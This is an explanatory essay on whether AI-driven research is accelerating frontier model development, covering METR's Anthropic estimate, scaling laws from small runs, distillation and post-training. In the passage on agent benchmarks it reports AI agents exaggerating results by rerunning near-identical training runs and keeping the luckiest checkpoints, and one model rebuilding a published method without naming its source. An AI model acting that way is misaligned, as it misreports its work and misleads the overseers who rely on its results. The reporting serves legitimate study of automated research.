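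According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and then continued at the old rate. The unreleased models are much harder to reconcile with that account. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

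METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also reports that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the two things readers would most need to judge whether compute is holding research back. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check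 of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. The check would have given outsiders one verified fact about how Anthropic uses its compute, though it wouldn't have separated final runs from experiments.

A change in training method could also explain faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models explain METR's finding less well, since the first ones came out during the earlier, slower period that METR used for comparison. A later change in training method could still have had a similar effect.

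### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Overall progress comes from better software and larger training runs. If the runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the rate of overall progress. It has to improve 2.5 times as fast if it normally accounts for two thirds of progress, and 3 times as fast if it accounts for half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

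Cotra assumes that experiment compute matters about as much as labour for software progress, so the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in software, or between 4 and 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as a faster lab works through the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help. She estimates roughly 10 times today, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

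The result depends heavily on how much compute matters. If software progresses 2.5 times as fast while experiment compute stays on its old path, Greenblatt's exponents imply a labour speed-up of 5.3 times, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. A labour exponent of 0.7 lowers that to 3.7 times, and 0.3 raises it to 21. Anthropic once made a more pessimistic assumption. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported a fourfold productivity gain and estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times that gain. A fortyfold requirement corresponds to a labour exponent of only about 0.25, which would make compute by far the more important input.

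Self-reports are weak evidence for any of these figures. Greenblatt thought the true speed-up from Mythos Preview was closer to 1.55 times than 4, because someone who finishes a particular task four times as fast with AI isn't four times as productive overall. The same doubt applies to the 12-fold figure that staff now report.

### How much came from extra experiments?

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it probably grew faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. If AI made researchers far more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more chips.

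His argument uses Greenblatt's formula. The value of one more chip for experiments rises with the amount of labour available to use it. If chips cost the same however many the lab buys, and AI multiplies labour by K, the lab does best by multiplying experiment compute by K as well. Software progress then rises by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

A 2.5-fold gain in software would therefore require researchers to be only 2.5 times as productive and to have 2.5 times as much experiment compute as the old trend would have provided. Tadepalli divides the credit in proportion to the exponents, so of the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, 44 percentage points go to AI labour and 36 to compute. The other 20% remains unexplained.

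Comments from Anthropic's staff fit this account. One researcher told METR that writing code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute were. METR saw no significant bottleneck in compute for experiments over the coming year, and Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can allocate more compute to them.

The weakest assumption is that extra chips always cost the same. A lab that wants more experiment compute has to buy scarce hardware or take chips away from training and customers, and both get harder as it adds more. Tadepalli calculates that AI would get 80% of the combined credit only if the cost of an extra chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute. Anthropic would then have made less than a third of the adjustment that constant costs would justify. He finds such a small response hard to believe, since frontier labs think constantly about how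 to allocate compute. But he is reasoning from what Anthropic should have done, and its actual figures for experiment compute would be much better evidence.

METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive and Anthropic gave them more chips as a result, then in one sense AI caused the whole gain, including the part that came from the chips. Counting this way is reasonable for a company that can keep buying hardware.

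In a software intelligence explosion, by contrast, the stock of chips is fixed, so researchers wouldn't get the extra compute for experiments. In the example, making researchers 2.5 times as productive would then make software progress only 1.65 times as fast. Overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration at Anthropic is real but is weaker evidence than it seems about what AI could do with the chips it already has.

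METR's result doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, either. Cunningham and colleagues published an estimate seven weeks before METR's assessment that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Both could be right, because a lab can move to a faster pace and stay there, or even slow down again as ideas get harder to find. But Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the loop may be getting stronger faster than even close observers thought.

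Google DeepMind's faster releases are weaker evidence of a strong self-improvement loop. Koray Kavukcuoglu attributes part of the faster schedule to recursive self-improvement, but a lab could also release models sooner by giving its researchers more chips.

### What losing half its chips would do to a lab

A cut in a lab's supply of chips would lengthen both the research and the training in each generation. Suppose a lab spends three months on research and then three months on training for each new model, and it loses half its compute.

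If the lab does everything else as before, the training run takes six months instead of three. Research slows less because, on Greenblatt's exponents, halving experiment compute slows software progress by about 27%. The same research then takes 1.4 times as long, or a little over four months instead of three. The whole generation takes about ten months instead of six.

Faster researchers could make up for only part of this. If they worked about 1.8 times as fast, the research would again take three months, but the run would still take six unless they also found a more efficient way to train the model.

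## Learning from small training runs instead of full ones

A lab that is short of time and chips can test its ideas on much smaller models. The fifth premise of the argument from training cycles is that labs can do this but must eventually train at full scale. Small runs could still shorten a generation a great deal if their results predict the results of a full run.

Small training runs use little compute and finish quickly. Suppose a final run needs 10^27 FLOP and takes 100 days on all of a lab's chips. One percent of that compute is enough for 100 experiments at a ten-thousandth of the scale. If the lab sets aside 1% of its chips, each experiment takes a day, so it can run all 100 in sequence during the full run, with each one building on the last. This lengthens the full run by only about a day. Getting 100 rounds of feedback from full-sized runs would take about 27 years.

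### Predicting a large run from small ones

During pretraining, researchers judge a language model mainly by its prediction error on text it hasn't seen. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that error. The simplest version is

error = E + aC^(−α),

where C is training compute. E is the irreducible error, which remains however much compute the lab uses, because nobody could predict every word of a text. The rest is the reducible error, and α sets how quickly it falls. With α at 0.05, multiplying compute by 100 cuts the reducible error by about 21%. The lab trains models of several sizes with the same recipe, finds the values of E, a and α that best fit the results, and calculates the error at full scale.

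In an early success, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the model's compute, according to the company's 2023 technical report.

A large model also needs good settings, and finding them by trial and error at full scale would take too much compute. The most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Normally, the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues showed how to adjust the initial weights and the updates in each layer so that the best learning rate stays about the same. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. Other researchers have since fitted scaling laws to the best settings, as Bergsma and colleagues did for batch size.

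Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Scale Experiments* that many methods for learning from small training runs work reasonably well. They attribute this to large models being less sensitive to the choice of settings. When they chose settings at random, 7.9% of the choices came close to the best achievable error in a model with 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% in a model with 134 million.

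The same finding may explain why earlier work concluded that scaling laws fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million weights were unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted theirs to models with 4 to 34 million weights and checked them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Few researchers search that thoroughly, although 256 runs with 4 million weights take only 0.4% as much compute as a single run with a billion.

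### When the better recipe looks worse

Choosing between two recipes is harder than predicting the error of one, because their error curves can cross. Suppose recipe A has a reducible error of x^−0.05 and recipe B has 1.1x^−0.06, where x is compute in multiples of the smallest run. B's error is higher at first but falls faster as compute grows.

| Compute (x) | Reducible error, A | Reducible error, B | Compute A needs to match B |
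|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.100 | 0.15 times as much |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.834 | 0.37 times |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.94 times |
| 1 million | 0.501 | 0.480 | 2.4 times |
| 100 million | 0.398 | 0.364 | 5.9 times |

The curves cross when x^0.01 equals 1.1, at an x of about 14,000. If the final run is at 100 million, a lab that tests at a ten-thousandth of that scale finds A very slightly ahead. It might well choose A, and would then need 5.9 times as much compute to match B in the final run.

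Fitting a curve to each recipe's results can predict the crossing, since B's error falls faster from the start. But a small measurement error can change the prediction a lot. If the lab has runs only up to an x of 100, measuring B's reducible error there 0.9% too high moves the predicted crossing from 14,000 to about 150,000, and measuring it 0.9% too low moves the crossing to about 2,800.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied where to put normalization layers in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. These layers keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and designers can put them before or after each main calculation. The field took nearly three years to settle on "before". The team reached the same conclusion by training about 1,500 small models, which together took as much compute as four or five models with a billion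 weights. But their extrapolations alone didn't support it. "After" eventually did better, at scales beyond those they tested, if each design had its own irreducible error, while "before" stayed ahead if the two designs shared one. The team chose "before" because it did better in the range they had measured and was easier to tune. That was sensible, but unlike a lab testing a new idea, they already knew the right answer.

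Small runs have also misled the field. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a lab with more compute should increase the size of its models much faster than the amount of training data. As a result, several of the large models that followed were trained on too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to details that distort results mostly in small models, such as how researchers count a model's weights and how slowly they raise the learning rate at the start of training.

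### How often do small runs pick the winner?

In the best direct test, *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 training-data recipes, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights. For every pair of recipes, they checked whether small models' results predicted which recipe would be better at a billion weights. Ranking the recipes by the results of models with 150 million weights gave the right answer for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the amount of data grew in proportion to model size, each 150-million-weight run used about 1/44 as much compute as a billion-weight run.

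Eight ways of fitting scaling laws across several sizes did no better than this simple ranking. That is disappointing, because a fitted curve should be able to predict that one recipe will overtake another as size grows, which a ranking at one size can't do. The recipes' curves did cross frequently, though Magnusson and colleagues say that real crossings are hard to tell apart from noise.

The choice of measure made a large difference. A small model gets nearly every question in a coding test wrong, so counting its correct answers reveals very little. Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer. With this measure, runs using 0.01% of the target compute predicted the winner over 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including two coding tests. Predictions for two mathematics tests stayed close to chance.

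An accuracy of 80% can still give a lab much of the possible gain. Suppose a training recipe involves 20 independent choices, each of which makes training 3% more efficient if the lab chooses correctly and 3% less efficient if it doesn't. A lab that got all 20 right would gain 81%. One that got 16 right would gain 42%, a little over half as much, with a tiny fraction of the compute. It would gain more if most of its mistakes were between options that performed almost equally well. The greater risk is in choices like the one between A and B, where a small difference in the small run becomes a sixfold difference in the full one.

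The 80% figure also comes from a modest jump in scale, from models with 150 million weights to models with a billion. A lab that predicts the results of a full run from one that used a ten-thousandth of the compute is extrapolating about 200 times further than Magnusson and colleagues did.

Predicting what a model will be able to do is harder than predicting its error. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On others it got worse with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. Even the ranking of two data sources could depend on the text used to measure prediction error. On a test of conversational question answering, one source looked better with error measured on web text, and the other looked better with error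 measured on computer code.

Predicting particular abilities matters less if the training data stays fixed. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on evidence that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities whenever they have the same prediction error, whatever their size or design. A researcher improving the network or the optimizer can then aim for a lower error. This approach doesn't work when the lab changes the data, which is why they limit their optimistic conclusion to research on the model itself.

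### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the biggest algorithmic improvements have historically not helped small and large models equally, which makes crossings more than a minor nuisance. They started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To see where the gains came from, they removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. At small scale, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to transformers, gave a combined gain of less than a factor of 10. Even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, the total was below 100.

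Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, all with fewer than 30 million weights, and found that the transformer's error fell faster as compute grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The team extended this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which it takes as typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated that switching to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain at that scale. Correcting the balance between model size and data adds a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains the team could reconstruct.

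The 352-fold figure comes from extrapolating tiny models across many orders of magnitude, so it has all the problems described above. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is sensitive to the LSTM's exponent, and that a more thorough search for good LSTM settings could narrow the gap. However, the earlier paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted formulas to historical models and found that changes in the scaling exponents had contributed very little. That finding is hard to confirm from historical data, because compute and algorithms improved together over those years. The controlled comparison is better evidence that some gains grow with scale, though it is weak evidence of how large they become.

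The transformer's advantage showed up in such small models that a lab could have seen it without a large run by comparing the slopes of the two curves. But Gundlach and colleagues made this comparison already knowing which design had won. They point out that some ideas may make small models worse and large ones better, and a lab with hundreds of candidates would normally drop those first.

Dependence on scale matters even more if the stock of chips is fixed, as in a software intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case:

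capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Start with both at 10, so capability is 100. If automated researchers raise A to 1,000 while compute stays the same, capability is still 100. If compute then grows to 100, capability jumps to 10,000. In the usual formula, A × T, it would have reached 10,000 as soon as the algorithms improved.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful reading of the history. Researchers may have found ideas that pay off at large scale because growing compute made those ideas worth looking for. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for other ideas. If so, past progress is weaker evidence of how fast algorithms could improve without more compute.

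The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives some idea of progress at a fixed scale. Contestants have to bring a model with 124 million weights to a set prediction error on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The contestants began far behind the state of the art, and techniques imported from existing research account for a factor of 6.7, compared with only 1.6 for ideas invented for the contest. Some of the speed-up came from using the chips better, not from reducing the number of operations. METR cites two analyses of progress since GPT-2 in 2019 that put the gain in FLOP efficiency at around 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates a threefold gain a year at the frontier, where compute has been growing. On these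 figures, efficiency doubles about every 16 months at a fixed small scale and about every seven and a half months at the frontier.

Small runs can still produce ideas that matter for large models. The optimizer Muon first appeared in the speedrun's third record and was later used to train two large Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. It is unclear how often this happens, because the list of records leaves out every idea that failed.

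Nearly all of this evidence concerns pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues leave out reinforcement learning and say that it may have scale effects of its own. One reason to expect such effects is that a model learns from a task with checkable answers only if some of its attempts succeed. If a large model solves a hard task 10% of the time, 16 attempts have an 81% chance of including at least one success. If a small model solves it once in 10,000 attempts, that chance is 0.16%, so the model learns nothing from nearly all of its practice. The lab can give the small model easier tasks, but then it is no longer testing the training it plans to do.

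### What AI researchers achieve with small runs

Small experiments suit automated researchers because each one is quick and produces a numerical result. In one of its studies of automated research, Anthropic chose models with 0.5 and 4 billion weights partly because each fine-tuning run would take less than two hours. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that turns hundreds of model-generated ideas into code and tests them in parallel. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project (2026) lets an AI agent improve a small training program through repeated experiments, and METR lists it among cases where agents have produced real speed-ups.

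AI might also reduce the number of experiments needed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

By April 2026, the speedrun's official history credited four of the 77 records to AI agents, each with a human partner. METR judged that none of the four was a deep idea, but that they looked much like other recent entries. One agent noticed that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

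In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) reported a much larger test on a version of the speedrun that counts weight updates instead of minutes. The company gave 18 models eight H200 chips and no internet access, and let the best runs continue for days. The models started from a program that needed 3,290 updates, while the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%.

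The number of updates also limits how far a lab can shorten a run by adding chips. Fable 5 cut the number of updates by 17%. If that reduction carried over to a 100-day run and the time per update stayed the same, the run would end 17 days sooner. Prime Intellect isn't confident that methods from such a small contest would carry over.

None of the agents found a fundamentally new method. Most had similar ideas, and the better agents did better because they experimented carefully. Weak models dropped an idea after one bad result or blamed the idea for their own bugs. Strong models repeated borderline tests, retried rejected ideas after the recipe had changed, and removed old improvements that had stopped helping. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) reports a similar gap in a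 smaller contest to train an image classifier on one chip, where Fable 5 beat two other models that mostly adjusted the length of the training schedule.

Agents do much worse when they have to come up with something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a post-training method as good as a recently published human one, which teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 chip-hours each, and neither had seen the paper on that method. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

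Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. Part of the difficulty is therefore getting a known idea to work.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest ones. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This is a serious problem for a lab that wants to choose its next training recipe from small experiments, because luck doesn't carry over to the full run. Prime Intellect guarded against it by requiring eight runs with fixed random seeds and a safety margin. A recipe that just misses the target would pass this test only about once in a thousand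 tries, but if automated researchers submitted 5,000 such recipes, about five would still get through.

Open-ended questions are harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results.

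Agents have done better on narrower problems in AI safety. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, in a model. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Like the speedrun, the task had a clear score to improve. A factor of 4.7 is also small compared with the difference in size between a typical small experiment and a frontier model.

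Current agents are therefore useful for tuning and combining known ideas. This work is valuable, since shallow and moderate ideas produced about 21 of the 31-fold improvement in the speedrun. It is much more doubtful that it will lead to the next change as important as the transformer.

### What the lab still has to find out at full scale

After small runs at a ten-thousandth of the final compute, a careful lab would test its best few recipes at larger scales before the full run, to catch crossings like the one between A and B. With the same 100-day final run, testing three finalists at a hundredth of full scale takes three days on all the chips. Testing them at a tenth takes 30 days and uses 30% of the final run's compute. The more gains depend on scale, the larger these tests need to be, and the less time small runs save.

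Some problems also don't show up until the training run is large. The lab then has to spread the work across many machines and watch for signs of failure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe this as particularly tricky in large runs, where engineers rely on rules of thumb and intervene as they go. A small run on a few dozen chips gives the lab hardly any practice at this. AI could help with the monitoring, but there is little evidence yet of how well.

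If an ability appears suddenly and is absent from every small model, the lab can't measure how good the large model will be at it, or test whether its safeguards work against misuse of it, until the large model exists. The lab needs time for those tests after training, however quickly it chose the training recipe. There may also be obstacles that nobody has noticed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) points out that some bottlenecks stay hidden until earlier ones are removed.

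Small runs mainly shorten the search for a better recipe. They could cut it from months to days if automated researchers keep improving, but the full training run and the tests that follow would still set a minimum generation time. Suppose an AI finds a 1% improvement in training efficiency every day for 100 days. The final recipe is 2.7 times as efficient as the original, but the AI is no better at research than it was on the first day.

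## Distillation and building on an existing model's weights

A lab with a good model doesn't have to start the successor's full training run from nothing, contrary to the assumption in the argument from training cycles. The lab can train the successor on the old model's outputs, or continue training the old weights. Either method might let the successor skip much of the run.

### How one model learns from another

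In ordinary pretraining, each update raises the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. In distillation, the new model (the student) instead learns to match the probabilities that a finished model (the teacher) assigns to every possible next token.

Suppose a sentence begins "The cat sat on the", and the teacher gives "mat" 60%, "sofa" 25% and "floor" 15%. The student minimises

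loss = −Σ p_T(a) log p_S(a),

where the sum covers every possible next token a, p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S is the student's. If the student's probabilities are 40%, 40% and 20%, the loss is 1.02. It reaches its minimum of 0.94 when the student matches the teacher exactly. From this one sentence the student learns that a sofa is also a likely place for a cat, which the text alone would not have told it.

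A student that learns only from other people's text, or from the teacher's, gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. A newer variant called on-policy distillation addresses this. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at the same point. The penalty for each token is

log p_S − log p_T.

The penalty for a token is zero if the student and teacher give it the same probability, and 3.9 if the student gives it 50% and the teacher gives it 1%. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares reinforcement learning to playing chess and hearing only who won, and on-policy distillation to having a coach who grades every move.

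The extra feedback saves a lot of compute. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen3 family of open models, where 17,920 chip-hours of reinforcement learning raised a small model's score on a mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation took 1,800 chip-hours and reached 74.4%.

In its own experiment, the company raised an 8-billion-weight model's score on the same test from 60% to 70%. Training the student took 8.2 × 10^19 FLOP, and grading its answers with a 32-billion-weight teacher would take another 8.4 × 10^19, though the company used a smaller teacher. These figures leave out the compute needed to create the teacher. Qwen3's developers trained on 36 trillion tokens, so at the usual six operations per weight per token, pretraining a 32-billion-weight model takes about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 40,000 times as much as the student's training and grading combined.

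### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights to find out when distillation is worthwhile. They found that it uses compute more efficiently than ordinary pretraining only if two conditions hold:

- the student's training stays below a certain amount of compute or data, which grows with the size of the student;
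- the teacher already exists, or the lab has other uses for it.

If a lab would have to train a teacher just to produce one student, it should train the student directly. Even when the teacher requires no extra compute, ordinary training matches distillation once the student has enough data.

Running the teacher also takes compute. Training a model on a token takes about three times as many operations as running it. If running the student on a token takes one unit of compute, training it takes three, and getting probabilities from a teacher ten times its size takes another ten. Each token then takes over four times as much compute as in ordinary training. A lab can spread the teacher's share over several students by storing its outputs and reusing them.

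A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student, because the teacher's outputs may be too hard for the student to imitate. In *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), the French company Mistral reports that its 14-billion-weight student learned more during pretraining from a 24-billion-weight teacher than from a much stronger one. The stronger teacher did help in post-training.

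Mistral first had to train the 24-billion-weight teacher. It then made the students by cutting parts out of the teacher and training what remained to imitate the original. Training the students took 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the Llama 3 models and 36 trillion for Qwen3. The largest student scored 79.4% on a broad knowledge test, just below the teacher's 81.0%, and beat the teacher on a mathematics test by 67.6% to 55.8%.

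*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports how much data was used to train both teacher and student. Apple first trained a model with about 3 billion weights on about 14 trillion tokens. It then enlarged a copy into a mixture-of-experts network, which contains many alternative sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It trained this copy on another trillion tokens. Finally, Apple repeated the last 1.4 trillion tokens of the small model's training with the enlarged copy as teacher.

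Apple says this made the teacher 90% cheaper to train. Distillation improved the small model, but the two extra steps still added 2.4 trillion tokens to the original 14 trillion. If every token took equally long, training lasted about 17% longer than it would have without distillation.

### Spreading a gain rather than creating it

Distillation shortens the training of a model that takes less compute to run than one the lab already has, but it helps much less with training the most capable model. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reports the savings for a family of models with 15, 8 and 4 billion weights. Deriving the two smaller models from the largest takes 40 times fewer training tokens per model than training them from scratch. Training the whole family still takes only 1.8 times less compute, because the lab has to train the largest model in full.

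*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the usual methods need a teacher at least as capable as the student, which a lab training the world's most capable model does not have. Labs that are behind can use a leading model as the teacher. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, smaller companies can multiply their effective compute severalfold by training on a leading model's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of doing this illicitly.

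Models that need less compute to run can still speed up research. Suppose a lab's chips can run 1,000 copies of its best model as AI researchers, and distillation produces a student that is just as good at research but needs a tenth of the compute to run. The lab can now run 10,000 AI researchers on the same chips. If each generation takes three months of research and three months of training, and Greenblatt's formula applies, ten times the labour makes the research about 3.5 times as fast. The research then takes about 26 days, and the generation shortens from six months to a little under four.

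That is probably too generous, because Greenblatt expects extra workers to help less than faster ones, and a real student would be somewhat worse than its teacher. But even with unlimited researchers, a generation would still take at least three months, because distillation does not shorten the next full training run.

### Training on a model's own improved outputs

Distillation does create a new gain when a model acts as its own teacher. This is sometimes possible because a model can often do better with a lot of compute than on its first attempt.

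Suppose a model solves a hard mathematics problem in 5% of its attempts. If it tries 100 times, it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. The lab checks the answers, keeps the correct ones and trains the model on them. If the model then solves similar problems half the time, one attempt is as likely to succeed as about 13 attempts were before the training, and the lab can move on to harder problems. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a similar way. It searched for better moves than its network would have picked, trained the network to predict those moves, and repeated the process. It mastered the game in four hours of training.

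A model can also teach itself without a search. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model can sometimes judge an answer better than it can write one. The lab gives one copy extra information, such as a worked solution, and that copy grades the attempts of another copy that sees only the question. The lab still needs the extra information and the compute to build a useful self-teacher.

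These methods matter for the argument from training cycles because they can improve the best existing model without a new pretraining run. How far a lab can repeat the process depends on its supply of suitable problems and on whether it can recognise a good answer.

Mathematics and coding are the easiest cases, because checking an answer is easier than finding it. Much of AI research is harder to check. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that a lot of the necessary data doesn't exist yet, because it is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for frontier labs, finds that a shortage of human experts limits how quickly the company can make good tasks. By some guesses, data generation already uses around 20% of labs' compute.

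Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines two limits that would appear as AI overtook human researchers. Labs now rely largely on human skill to improve their data, for example by paying experts to demonstrate a task. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better examples from scratch.

The other limit is that the next model will have little training data about a new method that an AI invents. Today's models understand transformers because people have written millions of articles and programs about them. If an AI invents a replacement, adding the AI's own paper to the training data wouldn't be enough. Current models need many varied examples, so the AI would have to write a large collection of them.

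Forethought expects these problems to slow a software intelligence explosion, but would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. It reasons that they slow every stage by about the same proportion. In the earlier example, where each loop takes 10% less time than the last, making every loop 50% longer increases the total from 1,000 days to 1,500, but progress still accelerates.

This depends on the handicap staying constant. If finding better data became 20% slower with every loop, each loop would take 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times as long as the last, instead of 0.9 times. Forethought's case for a constant handicap is plausible where answers remain easy to check, but weaker for research judgement, where even people often need years to find out who was right.

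### New post-training on an old base

A lab can also reuse the old model's weights. The quickest way is to post-train the same pretrained base again with better methods, as Google did with the Gemini 3 family.

Post-training can change a model a great deal. Mistral tested its three small models on difficult science questions, both as bases and after post-training for reasoning:

| Model size | Base | After post-training for reasoning |
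|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 33.8% | 53.4% |
| 8 billion weights | 39.9% | 66.8% |
| 14 billion weights | 39.9% | 71.2% |

Post-training added 20 to 31 percentage points, while the largest base model scored only about 6 points higher than the smallest. Part of the increase comes from letting the post-trained models reason at length before they answer, which takes extra compute on every run. Post-training also widened the gap between the largest and smallest models from about 6 points to 18, so a lab that keeps post-training an old base may lose more performance than a comparison of base models would suggest.

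None of this shows how much of the recent progress at the frontier came from post-training, but other evidence suggests that a large share did. Epoch AI linked the recent acceleration in capabilities to reasoning models, which labs create through post-training, and OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Base models are still improving too. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the smaller of DeepSeek's two new base models beats its previous one on most benchmarks. Measuring post-training's share directly would require applying today's post-training to a base model from a few years ago and comparing the result with a current model.

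DeepSeek also divided up post-training by training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and tool use, then combining them into a single model with on-policy distillation. A lab can train such specialists in parallel. If each of four specialists takes ten days to train and combining them takes five, the whole process takes 15 days instead of the 45 it would take if the lab trained them one after another. This helps when practice tasks take so long that a single reinforcement learning run can't make good use of all the chips.

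When a new base model arrives, the lab normally has to post-train it from the beginning. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested a shortcut that uses an older, smaller model to speed up its successor's reinforcement learning. Copying the old model can hold the new one back. SIA-Lab, run by Tsinghua University and ByteDance, found that ordinary on-policy distillation from a weaker teacher lowered a student's mathematics score from 56.7 to about 50. The method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) transfers only what reinforcement learning changed in the teacher, and it improved the student.

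Park and colleagues also use that change, but only to adjust the student's own learning. If g is the update that the student's checked answers call for, and d is the direction in which reinforcement learning moved the teacher, the student makes the update

g + λ(d·g)d,

where λ sets the strength of the adjustment and d has length 1. The part of the update that lies along d gets larger, whether it agrees with the teacher's change or opposes it, and the rest stays the same. The student's own results therefore still decide what it learns.

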